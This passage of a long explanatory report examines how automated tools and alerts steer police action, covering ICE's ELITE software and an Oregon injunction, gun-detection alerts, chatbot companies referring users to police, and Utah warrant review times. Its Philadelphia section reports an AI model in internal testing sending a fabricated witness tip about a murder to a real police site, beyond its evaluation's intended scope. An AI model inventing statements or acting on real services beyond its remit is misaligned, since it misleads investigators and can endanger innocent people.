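On 4 February 2026, Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. To grant it, he had to find that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He explained his decision in an opinion on 27 February.

He found ample evidence that ICE in Oregon had a practice of arresting people without a warrant and without considering whether each person was likely to escape. ICE must now consider this before any warrantless arrest in the state. It must also document its reasons and report on these arrests every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

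Kasubhai also commented on the software, warning that inaccurate data could lead agents to people who were lawfully present and noting that only fingerprints could establish identity with certainty. But he did not ban ELITE or Mobile Fortify, order ICE to test them or rule that their use was unlawful. Even if ELITE had been right about every person in Woodburn, the arrests would still have broken the rule, because the officers had not considered whether anyone was likely to flee. ICE could comply with the injunction and still choose towns from the same map.

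The case of another plaintiff, Victor Cruz Gamez, shows why the assessment matters. He was a 56-year-old grandfather who had lived in the United States since 1999 and had a work permit and a pending visa application. Officers arrested him on his way home from work, and ICE held him for three weeks. A few questions about his home, job and family would have suggested that he was unlikely to disappear. A government lawyer apologised to him in court.

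The court also heard about a raid in which two armed agents burst into a bedroom looking for someone who did not live there, according to CBS News' *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon*. It is not publicly known whether the address came from ELITE.

Agents also don't need software to select a category. In Los Angeles, Border Patrol agents arrested workers at car washes and in a Home Depot car park. At one car wash in August 2025, an agent handcuffed a man within seconds, although he said he had papers. Officials released him later that day after identifying him from his fingerprints as a lawful permanent resident, according to CalMatters' *Judge*. In September 2026, Frimpong issued an order much like Kasubhai's. Replacing ELITE with a better tool would therefore not end the practice, though a tool that can search a whole state makes it much easier to do on a large scale.

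The Department of Homeland Security rejects these criticisms. After the February order, its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, told Fox News that "open-borders groups and activist judges" were trying to stop deportations, and that the department follows the Constitution. In her statement, reported in *Federal judge rules against DHS on warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon*, she did not address the testimony about ELITE. In court, government lawyers argued more specifically that a memo Todd Lyons issued in January already required agents to assess and record the likelihood of escape. Kasubhai doubted that the memo described what officers were actually doing. CBS News also reports that the memo widened the grounds on which officers could decide that someone might escape.

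### Is ELITE only address software?

The Department of Homeland Security does not classify ELITE as high-impact. Its stated reason is that ELITE only supplies "normalized address data", meaning addresses converted to a consistent format, and is not a principal basis for legally significant decisions.

The description fits one use of the tool, in which ICE already has grounds to arrest a named person and uses ELITE like a directory to look up where he lives. A wrong address can still send officers to the wrong home, but ICE has not used the tool to choose whom to look for.

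A test that looks at the basis for the final decision fits badly when officers use the map to decide where to go, because it can miss a tool that determines whom they encounter. The department could reply that choosing a town is not a legally significant decision, and that each arrest rests on what officers learn once they get there. That reply would be persuasive if officers learned a lot, but in Woodburn they had a van whose driver they had not identified and a face search that gave two answers.

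Palantir has said publicly that its government customers control their data and decide how to use its software. The company did not choose the apartment complex in Woodburn. But a supplier can affect how customers use a map, for example by showing the age of an address record next to its pin or by requiring officers to open a person's file before adding them to an operation.

### The Oregon case since February

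The injunction let the plaintiffs' lawyers check ICE's records, and they found serious problems. On 26 July 2026 officers followed two men driving towards Emigrant Lake, near Ashland. The officers had identified the driver through a vehicle check but did not know who the passenger was. They arrested both men. In his report, an officer referred to as J.G. wrote that the team had identified the passenger beforehand and had a warrant for him.

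J.G. admitted at a hearing in September that this was untrue. He said he had copied much of the driver's report and failed to correct it, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Judge Destroys ICE Credibility*. Kasubhai did not believe it was a mistake and ruled on 2 November that J.G. had "lied in an official record" to make the arrest look lawful, and that ICE had repeatedly violated the injunction.

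ICE had disclosed 13 warrantless arrests in Oregon between early February and early August. Its own data recorded 574 arrests of all kinds up to the end of July, 504 of them in the community rather than in jails or other custody. Those totals do not show how many arrests lacked a valid warrant, but Kasubhai found that the number was significantly higher than 13. In at least two arrests, officers had identified people with licence plate readers, according to KLCC's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026). Many reports used nearly identical wording to say that officers were unaware of any community ties, which an officer could truthfully write without having asked about them.

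The government denies violating the order. Kasubhai has now required ICE to give the plaintiffs' lawyers the documents for civil immigration arrests in Oregon, including those it says it made with a warrant. For arrests since 1 September, it must also hand over body camera footage or swear that none exists. Footage can be a better check than a report. In the Los Angeles case, agents justified one arrest partly by saying the man had fled, but the video showed him working in the same spot until an agent called him over.

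These records may also reveal more about the software, though the injunction does not specifically require that. In September Kasubhai ordered ICE to hand over documents it had redacted as sensitive law enforcement material. He also allowed questions about missing documents and data from an agent identified as J.B.

The docket in Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* shows that Kasubhai certified the class in June, which lets the plaintiffs sue on behalf of others arrested in the same way. In August he refused to suspend or dismiss the case. The government has filed two appeals with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which could narrow or overturn the injunction. The injunction was still under appeal in early November.

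Judges in Colorado and Washington, D.C., have issued similar orders, according to CalMatters, but plaintiffs in Minnesota failed to get one. Judge Eric Tostrud thought they would probably succeed in showing that ICE had an unlawful arrest policy, but he refused an injunction in March 2026 because they could not show that officers were likely to stop them again. Kavanaugh had doubted the Los Angeles plaintiffs' right to sue for a similar reason. This requirement makes sweeps particularly hard to challenge, because the more people a category covers, the harder it is for any one of them to prove that officers will stop him again.

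### How far Xinjiang and Oregon compare

In both Xinjiang and Oregon, officials gathered records that people had created in their daily lives, and choices made centrally about those records helped determine whom officers would confront. Arrest also came before proof in both places: officers in Xinjiang were told to detain people they could not clear, and the plaintiffs' lawyers in Oregon described the practice there as "arrest first, justify later".

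Outside review differed greatly between the two cases. M-J-M-A- filed a petition in federal court on the day of her arrest and was free by the hearing on 4 November. Her lawyers questioned ICE officers under oath, and a judge then restricted the agency's practices across the state. The people on the Aksu list had no comparable way to challenge their detention, and outsiders know about their cases mostly from leaks.

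But the American review came after the arrests. Unlike many detainees, M-J-M-A- got a lawyer quickly. ICE also kept breaking the judge's rules for months after they were set. For review before an arrest, both systems relied mainly on officers from the agency that wanted to make it.

The comparison does not hold for the two systems' purposes. The Xinjiang platform flagged lawful behaviour, much of it religious, which the authorities used as grounds for sending people to indoctrination camps. ELITE is supposed to help ICE find people it can legally deport. The scale of the harm is also very different. By credible estimates, the Xinjiang camps held up to a million people. Nobody outside the US government knows how many arrests began with ELITE, so outsiders cannot say how often it has led to an unlawful one.

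### A list of predicted offenders in Florida

Police can list people by name without having individual suspicion of each one. In 2011 Chris Nocco, the sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, started a programme meant to prevent crime by identifying likely offenders. His office gave residents points for their arrests, even when prosecutors had dropped the charges. Appearing in five or more police reports could also raise a person's score, even if the reports listed them as a witness or victim. Analysts then used the scores and their own judgement to choose targets.

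Deputies visited these people at home repeatedly, usually without a warrant or a new crime to investigate. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the programme had targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies went to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old with one arrest for stealing motorised bicycles, at least 21 times in under five months. They also fined families for things like overgrown grass and missing house numbers. A former deputy said the orders were to make people's lives miserable until they moved away or sued.

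More visits also gave deputies more chances to find something to record. A new citation or arrest could seem to confirm that the person belonged on the list, even if the same number of visits to any other house on the street would have turned up as much.

The sheriff's office said the programme had reduced burglary and theft. Both had fallen, but the newspaper found similar declines in nearby areas without one.

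Four residents sued in 2021 with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. The sheriff's office settled in December 2024. It admitted violating their constitutional rights, paid them $105,000 and agreed not to revive the programme, which it had already ended. Court review worked in Pasco County, but the settlement came more than three years after the lawsuit and 13 years after the visits began.

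## Alerts and tips that bring armed officers to the door

ICE can spend days choosing where to hold a sweep, but police have only minutes to respond to an alert about a gun, and they usually send armed officers without asking a judge or prosecutor. Only whoever reviews the alert or the dispatcher who takes the call could stop the operation in time.

The justification for skipping authorisation is that people could die during the wait. Urgency is real when harm is likely to happen before a check can finish, but officials are only assuming it if they act without finding out how likely the harm is or how long a check would take. If someone is firing in a school corridor, even a one-minute check may be too slow. If a camera image might show a gun, the urgency depends on how soon a competent person can look at it. Often this check causes no delay, because somebody can do it while officers are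 driving to the scene.

In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that police may enter a home without a warrant if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one, but the Court held the search unlawful because they had no reason to suspect him apart from the call. It refused to make an exception for guns, but left open whether police would need less evidence if the caller had reported a bomb, or if the search took place in a school or an airport. An alert from weapon-detection software is much like the call in *J.L.*, but it includes an image.

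### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. Software called Omnilert, which searches the school system's camera images for guns, flagged him. Police arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched him. He was unarmed. Allen told WMAR-2 News, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that about eight police cars came.

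A person was supposed to check the alert first, and three people did. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, says that trained staff in the school system's safety department look at each alert and either validate it and call the police, or cancel it, after which nobody takes further action. Principals and some other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for their information. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news site, Omnilert says that its own monitoring team had also looked at the image.

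| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrived |

The review therefore took about two minutes and reached the right answer 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. There was no real urgency left by the time anyone called the precinct, but the principal did not know that.

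Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to "overlook the cancellation text message", according to the Banner. The principal noticed the message only after trying to reach the safety staff and hearing from the police that they had already cleared the school grounds.

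Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department, and one police employee had helped to cancel it. But the arriving officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which did not mention the software, the picture or the cancellation. An officer who hears those words has good reason to draw a gun. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general warned that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

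The alert by itself was weak evidence. The school system has received thousands of alerts since it bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Anyone who knew that figure would have expected the safety staff to cancel this alert too. The low rate also means that staff get a lot of practice at dismissing alerts, which could be dangerous when an alert is correct.

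It is not entirely clear what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general thought the cause was the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was holding an unidentified object near his hip or pocket. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects racial bias and asks whether the principal would have reported a group of white students. The inspector general found no bias, noting that the software assesses objects and ignores race. That does not fully answer Davis, because his question is about the principal, and because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Finding out whether it does would require comparing false alerts between groups.

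According to GovTech, school officials said at the time that Omnilert had worked as intended, and the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, rejected calls for a comprehensive evaluation. They had a point, since the software is meant to flag doubtful objects so that people can reject the harmless ones. But the same procedure sent an unreviewed alert to a worried principal's phone.

The inspector general's investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended the original training, because the school system had no attendance logs. The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. The investigators also advised staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. The school system accepted the recommendations.

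Training depends on people remembering it when they are frightened. A simpler protection would be to withhold alerts from principals until the safety staff have validated them, but a principal could then lose two minutes in which to lock the doors, which matters if the gun is real. Dispatchers could also phone the safety office whenever a school reports a gun. At Kenwood, they had six minutes to do this while the first officer was on the way.

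### Gunshot detection

Gunshot detection systems use microphones around a city to pick up loud bangs and work out where they came from. With ShotSpotter, the best-known system, a company employee listens to the recording before alerting the police, normally within a minute. Officers then drive to the location expecting to meet someone with a gun.

In August 2021 Chicago's inspector general published a review of 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%, so they usually arrived ready for a gunman and found no sign of one. The other alerts were not necessarily false, because people who fire guns tend to leave, revolvers do not eject cartridge cases, and more than 8,000 of the alerts had no recorded outcome. The inspector general also found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason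 for stopping or searching people there.

A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found that police had confirmed shootings after only 13% of the alerts they answered in June 2023 from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. In January 2024, a Chicago officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert shot at a boy who had been setting off fireworks, and missed. Chicago stopped using the system that September, while New York kept it.

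Supporters of the system argue that residents often do not report gunfire, so without an alert a wounded person may lie in the street without help coming. Such an emergency is a good reason for police to drive there quickly, but a weaker reason to stop whoever is nearby. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court allowed police to stop a car leaving the scene of an alert because they also had emergency calls and other evidence, but it doubted that a single alert would have been enough.

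Fast responses also take officers away from other work. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after a Chicago police district began using ShotSpotter, its officers took longer to reach people who had called for help.

### When an AI company reports a user

Chatbot companies have become another source of urgent warnings. Their software scans conversations for signs of violence, an employee reads the ones it flags, and the company may then report the user to the police. No court is involved up to that point, and the police usually have only the company's account of the conversation.

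On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office in Florida, and a day later she wrote that she had got a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring picked out the statements, and a human review team read them and alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Prosecutors charged her on 30 September with making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, a felony. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said she told deputies that she used AI like a "diary".

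If the allegations are true, the police had more than an angry sentence, because she had named a nearby target and mentioned a weapon. Her remark about a diary would help in judging whether she meant to threaten anybody. It would be much less reassuring about whether she meant to act on her words, since people also put real plans in diaries.

In the second case, on 24 November 2026, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, threatened in messages to Claude to go to Anthropic's headquarters in California and blow it up, and to send explosives there as cargo. Anthropic sent his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. They traced his internet address to an apartment and searched it for explosives at about 11 a.m. on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would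 'Blow Up'*. They found nothing. The man said he had been angry about Claude's answers and had sworn at it as a joke.

The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that police then closed the case. Other accounts say police were still considering charges. Both may be right, since officers decided at the apartment that the man posed no danger, but had not settled whether a threat typed to a chatbot is a crime. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) notes that it is unclear which user details the FBI received or whether it saw the earlier parts of the conversation.

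Eight days passed between the messages and the search. Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI at once, so most of the delay came later, and some of it was unavoidable because the police had to identify the man. But if he had been about to send a bomb, eight days would probably have been too long. The police could have used some of that time to find out whether he had bought anything dangerous or booked a flight, and perhaps they did. It was sensible to keep the tactical unit in reserve and let ordinary officers go to the door first.

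Anthropic had made a similar report in August, about a man in San Francisco. According to a police report that the San Francisco Standard obtained and Freedom Bunker summarises, he wrote that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told the police four days later, and they had not arrested or charged him by early September. He may have seemed at least as dangerous from the written record as the man in Namyangju, whose home police searched, so a user cannot easily predict what a referral will lead to.

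In both cases the threat was against Anthropic itself. Anyone who receives a threat may call the police, but a company's staff could find it harder to judge calmly whether a message is a joke when it mentions the building they work in. Police should know that the company assessing the threat is also its target.

A referral by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, led to a court sentence. The user was a 25-year-old former analyst at the bank Goldman Sachs. After his 21-year-old girlfriend in Florida left him, he discussed her habits and favourite places with ChatGPT, and later described in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill her. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which informed investigators in Palm Beach. A court gave him eight years' probation, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, which cites the German newspaper Bild.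 He may not contact the woman or own a gun, and he must wear an electronic tag for two years. He had named a real person in his messages and shown that he knew where to find her, so investigators could check the details with her and warn her.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI did not alert the police before the worst of the known cases. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's systems had flagged her conversations about gun violence months earlier and that staff had reviewed them. The company banned her account in June 2025. It considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone.

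After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its referral criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under the new ones. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. A referral might have persuaded them to look again at who had access to guns, or they might only have added it to their existing file.

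Banning the account did little for safety. It ended the account's conversations, which were the company's best source of information about the user, without alerting anyone who could have visited her.

### How serious a threat has to be

Anthropic's privacy policy, as Constantin quotes it, allows the company to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm does not have to be imminent. But when a government makes an emergency request, the company will hand over data without legal process only if it believes there is a risk of "imminent physical harm or death". It can therefore volunteer data in some situations where it would refuse a government's emergency request.

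According to bzh.life, if OpenAI's systems find a real and immediate threat to other people, staff may review the conversation and, if necessary, pass it to the police. A strict reading of "immediate" would have excluded the Tumbler Ridge conversations, even if the staff had believed every word, because they took place about eight months before the attack.

American law sets a similar threshold in the Stored Communications Act, which lets covered companies voluntarily disclose the contents of users' messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Damage to property is not enough. The Act dates from 1986, and its application to chatbot conversations is less settled.

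The case for companies referring more users to the police is that a person who plans an attack alone may tell nobody except a chatbot. The company's employees cannot visit him, talk to his family or find out whether he owns a gun, but the police can. They may also hold other reports about him that make an ambiguous message much more worrying. Missing a real attack can lead to many deaths, whereas a mistaken referral may put an innocent person through an unpleasant conversation at the door.

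People who want fewer referrals can argue that a referral may bring a tactical team to the user's door. Far more users write fiction, vent their anger or describe thoughts that frighten them than plan an attack. Because attacks are rare, a low threshold for referral will mostly produce false alarms. It could also discourage people with violent thoughts from discussing them, which would remove both the warning and a chance to calm them down. Referrals are riskier for users in countries where the police are violent or the law punishes insults to the government.

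The disagreement depends heavily on what the police do with a referral. If they treat it as a lead, read the whole conversation and start with a phone call or a visit by two officers, companies can reasonably report doubtful cases. If every referral brings armed officers, a company that sends 100 doubtful reports to catch one attacker puts 99 other households at risk. Companies could help by sending the surrounding conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and by stating how sure they are of the user's identity and why they think the case is urgent.

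Neither company's published threshold is enough to count mistakes, which would require figures for how many conversations the software flags, how many the staff refer, and what the police find. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it referred the man in Namyangju.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was using the model to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site where the public can send information about unsolved killings. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote in the site's form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get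 in touch if this was relevant.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. That may well be true, but a detective would have seen only a message from an apparent witness.

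The site's spam filter stopped the AI model's false homicide tip before it reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center, where staff vet tips and pass them on, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police have not explained why the filter caught it. Spam filters look for signs of junk mail and cannot tell whether a witness is telling the truth, so a false tip with a name and a phone number might have got through.

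FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that Philadelphia police require human review of all tips, so a person would have read this one. A careful reviewer could have compared the message with the page and wondered which description the writer meant. But real witnesses are often vague, and the police may have an unpublished description. This tip would probably have led nowhere, because it named no one and left no way to contact the sender. If a model invented a name or an address, the reviewer would have something to follow up, and detectives could visit an innocent person.

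Detectives can spend days checking a tip about an old murder, but a dispatcher who receives an equally plausible report of a man with a gun has to send someone at once. People who make hoax emergency calls to send armed police to someone's home, a practice called swatting, rely on this immediate response.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police had not noticed the tip and, according to Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, found it in the site's records after Anthropic told them where to look. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic ended the test and widened its restrictions on internet access during internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of unintended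 behaviour, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

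## The time review takes and the cost of delay

Detectives can take their time checking a tip about an old murder, but they may not have time to check a bomb threat. Whether police should check before they act depends on how likely the assessment is to be wrong, how good the check is, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When a check is worth the wait

Let q be the chance that an assessment is wrong, and c the share of errors that a review would catch. W is the harm of a wrongful raid, and L is the harm that delay causes when the assessment is right. A review prevents a wrongful raid only if the assessment is wrong and the reviewer notices, so its expected benefit is q·c·W. The delay does harm only if the assessment is right, so its expected cost is (1 − q)·L. Review pays when

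q·c·W > (1 − q)·L.

Suppose 20% of assessments are wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors, and a wrongful raid does 100 units of harm. Review then prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units of harm per assessment. If delaying a justified raid does L units of harm, review also causes an average of 0.8 × L. The two are equal when L is 12.5, so police should review first unless the delay would do more than an eighth as much harm as a wrongful raid.

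Suppose a suspected bomb would do 10,000 units of harm if it exploded, and a real bomb has a 10% chance of going off during an hour-long check. L is then 1,000, and the check adds 800 units of expected harm while preventing 10. Police should act at once, even if nine out of ten such warnings were false, because the check would still add 100 units and prevent 45. But if a two-minute phone call caught just as many errors, L would fall to about 33. With nine in ten warnings false, the call would add about 3 units of expected harm and prevent 45.

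Delay does much less harm when the fraud is months old. The culprit has been free since the spring, so taking one more day to call a suspect's employer might add 0.5 units of harm. The call prevents 10 units of expected harm and adds 0.4. It would still be just worth making if only one assessment in 100 were wrong.

Reviewers can use the same calculation to decide when to stop checking. If another day of work would catch a further 10% of the errors, it would gain 2, so it would be worthwhile only if the extra delay did less than 2.5 units of harm.

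All these inputs are invented, and few agencies could supply real ones. If q could be between 5% and 40% and c between 10% and 70%, the break-even value of L could be between about 0.5 and 47. The answer is the same across that range for the fraud and the hour-long bomb check, which fall outside it, but it could change for many cases within it.

The formula also leaves out the chance that reviewers reject a correct assessment. W includes only the suspect's loss, but a wrongful arrest can also lead police to stop looking for the real culprit, who may then harm someone else.

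A more serious problem is that it adds up harms that fall on different people. The person in handcuffs bears W, while victims and the public bear L. The official who decides usually bears neither. That official may expect far more blame for an attack that followed a delay than for a raid on the wrong flat, and so may overestimate L. The law also limits what this sum can justify, since police need probable cause for an arrest even when a quick one would do more good than harm on average.

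### How many minutes each assessment gets

Twenty reviewers on duty at all hours provide 28,800 minutes of review time a day. That allows about 29 minutes per assessment if a system produces 1,000 a day, and less than 3 minutes if it produces 10,000. Staffing this takes 84 employees working 40 hours a week, plus cover for holidays and breaks.

A reviewer with 29 minutes can open the original image, look at the other candidates, check the date of the address and phone somebody, while three minutes is only enough to read a summary. Reviewers will therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors as the volume rises. Suppose one assessment in five is wrong and officers act on everything that reviewers do not stop. If reviewers catch half of the errors among 1,000 assessments a day, 100 wrongful operations go ahead each day. If they catch a tenth of the errors among 10,000, 1,800 go ahead, which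 is 18 times as many from ten times the volume.

An agency could keep the 29-minute review by having 200 reviewers on duty. It could also limit assessments to the number its staff can check, but that is hard to justify to anyone who has just paid for a faster system. Armed forces face the same problem when they choose targets at the pace of the 2026 strikes on Iran.

### How long judges in Utah take

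Some of the best measurements of how long officials spend on a check come from Utah's electronic warrant system. *Unwarranted Warrants*, published in the Harvard Law Review in June 2025, covers 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. More than 3,200 officers filed them, and almost 120 judges and magistrates decided them. The study is not about AI, but an American detective who wants to search a home after a face match usually has to go through the same kind of review.

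The system records, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. The researchers counted all the time in between, including any spent editing the warrant or doing something else. In *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), a Proof Over Precedent podcast interview, they describe the result as the longest a judge could have spent on the review.

Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, or 90% and 97% counting those that officers withdrew. The median review time of three minutes barely changed when the researchers excluded the kinds of application that judges might reasonably read quickly.

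| Applications | Median review time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| All | 3:03 |
| Denied | 6:54 |
| Approved | 2:50 |
| Approved, without drink-driving cases | 3:11 |
| Approved on first review | 2:53 |
| Approved, without near-duplicates | 2:38 |

Three minutes may be enough to review many applications. The median approved application ran to 979 words, but only about 465 of those set out the facts, and an ordinary adult reads that many in two minutes. The researchers interviewed judges, who disagreed about whether three minutes was enough.

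More worryingly, longer applications hardly took longer to approve. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure may understate the link because a few judges left applications open for hours, and length did matter somewhat once the researchers allowed for other factors. But in a sample of 40 applications approved within a minute, one judge had taken 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock entry into a home, on an application of almost 2,700 words that was dense with facts. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that did not identify whose phone it was.

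Judges also differed greatly. In one district, the slowest typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved less than 80%. Several police officers told the researchers they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

### The case for the judges

The study's averages are compatible with the 12 minutes that Utah's judiciary reports. The mean was almost 23 minutes, or about nine once the researchers had removed 17 reviews that each appeared to last more than 60 hours. In earlier data from the same system, reported in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, the mean was about eight minutes, although judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three. In its statement to KSL NewsRadio, the judiciary did not identify the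 errors it says it found in the researchers' data.

Todd Shaughnessy, a Utah judge, gave The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) several innocent explanations for quick warrant approvals. An officer may have phoned to discuss the case before the judge opened the file. Police may submit as many as 70 affidavits about one crime scene, changing only a sentence or two in each, and he skips to the new part. Requests for a suspected drunk driver's blood are short and simple, and they made up about a third of the nearly 300 warrants that judges had approved in under 30 seconds.

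The later study found that near-duplicates and drink-driving cases do not explain the three-minute median. The researchers could not measure phone calls, but judges told them these were fairly rare. Electronic warrants do not seem to be the cause either, because researchers in a 1985 study watched 84 warrant proceedings in person and recorded a median of two minutes and 12 seconds.

The researchers agree that good applications may explain much of the high approval rate, since officers learn what judges accept and have little reason to submit anything else. They read a random sample of 231 approved applications and thought that most deserved approval, though several had very weak grounds. Nobody knows what share judges ought to approve, or how long a proper review should take.

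Michael Drechsel, a court administrator, argued that review time is the wrong measure and that the right one is whether judges approve searches without probable cause. He is right, but the courts have few ways of finding out when that happens. Defence lawyers can challenge a warrant after charges are filed, but they rarely do. Steven Burton of the state's defence lawyers' association pointed out that when police search a home and find nothing, there is usually no prosecution in which to challenge the warrant. Even when a challenge succeeds, the judge who approved the warrant often never hears about it, because a different judge handles the case.

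Judges took more than twice as long to deny an application as to approve one, which suggests they slow down when something looks wrong. That habit does not help when an affidavit looks routine because the officer left out the face search, as Weller's detective did.

### Whether haste caused the known wrongful arrests

In the known cases where police arrested the wrong person after a face match, they usually had weeks or months before the arrest, not hours, which suggests that haste was not the main cause. The table counts from the date of the match where that is public. Otherwise it counts from the offence, which overstates how long police had the name.

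| Person arrested | Time before the arrest | What police could have noticed or checked |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger | Hours at most, from the match | Several identity documents in his own name |
| Porcha Woodruff | Under three weeks, from the offence | She was eight months pregnant |
| Angela Lipps | At least six weeks, from the last theft | Bank records that placed her in Tennessee |
| Trevis Williams | About two months, from the offence | He was eight inches taller than the suspect |
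| Alain Vizcay Osorio | About five months, from the offence | He had been at work in Nebraska |
| Robert Dillon | Eight months, from the match | He lived 300 miles from a suspect known as a regular customer |
| Robert Williams | Ten months, from the match | The witness had seen the thief only on video |

Only Killinger's arrest was quick, and there was no emergency. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* draws on his lawsuit and the officer's testimony. In September 2023, the face recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Killinger to a man it had banned for falling asleep there. Security staff stopped Killinger as he was leaving. He showed the police officer, Richard Jager, a driving licence with his own photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that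 fingerprints could establish his identity. Killinger says he spent several hours in handcuffs.

Jager sought a second opinion, which took only a phone call. But the sergeant gave the match more weight than the documents and chose to establish Killinger's identity by arresting him. If Jager and the sergeant had let him leave, they would have lost only the chance to charge somebody with trespassing. Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened.

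In the other cases, police moved slowly but were still not careful, even about physical differences that take seconds to spot. In *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*, Cranmore (2025) reports that New York police jailed Trevis Williams for two days although he was also about 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. In the Lipps case, the thefts took place in April and May 2025, and Lipps was arrested in July. Her lawsuit alleges that the detective also overlooked a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage did not have, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*.

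Some checks take longer, and laboratory work can take weeks, but police can watch or interview a suspect in the meantime. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019. Parks alleged in his lawsuit that they had failed to obtain DNA or fingerprints that the suspect left at the scene, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Washington Post reviewed the eight wrongful arrests it knew of in January 2025 and concluded that basic police work, such as checking alibis, could probably have cleared most of the people before they were arrested, according to an article in the same database.

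Seven cases with usable dates cannot show how often haste causes wrongful arrests. Elapsed time also differs from working time. A detective with 40 open cases may let a file sit for six months, then spend one rushed hour on it. Haste explains armed responses to gun alerts better than it explains wrongful arrests, though at Kenwood High School the reviewers had finished long before the police arrived.

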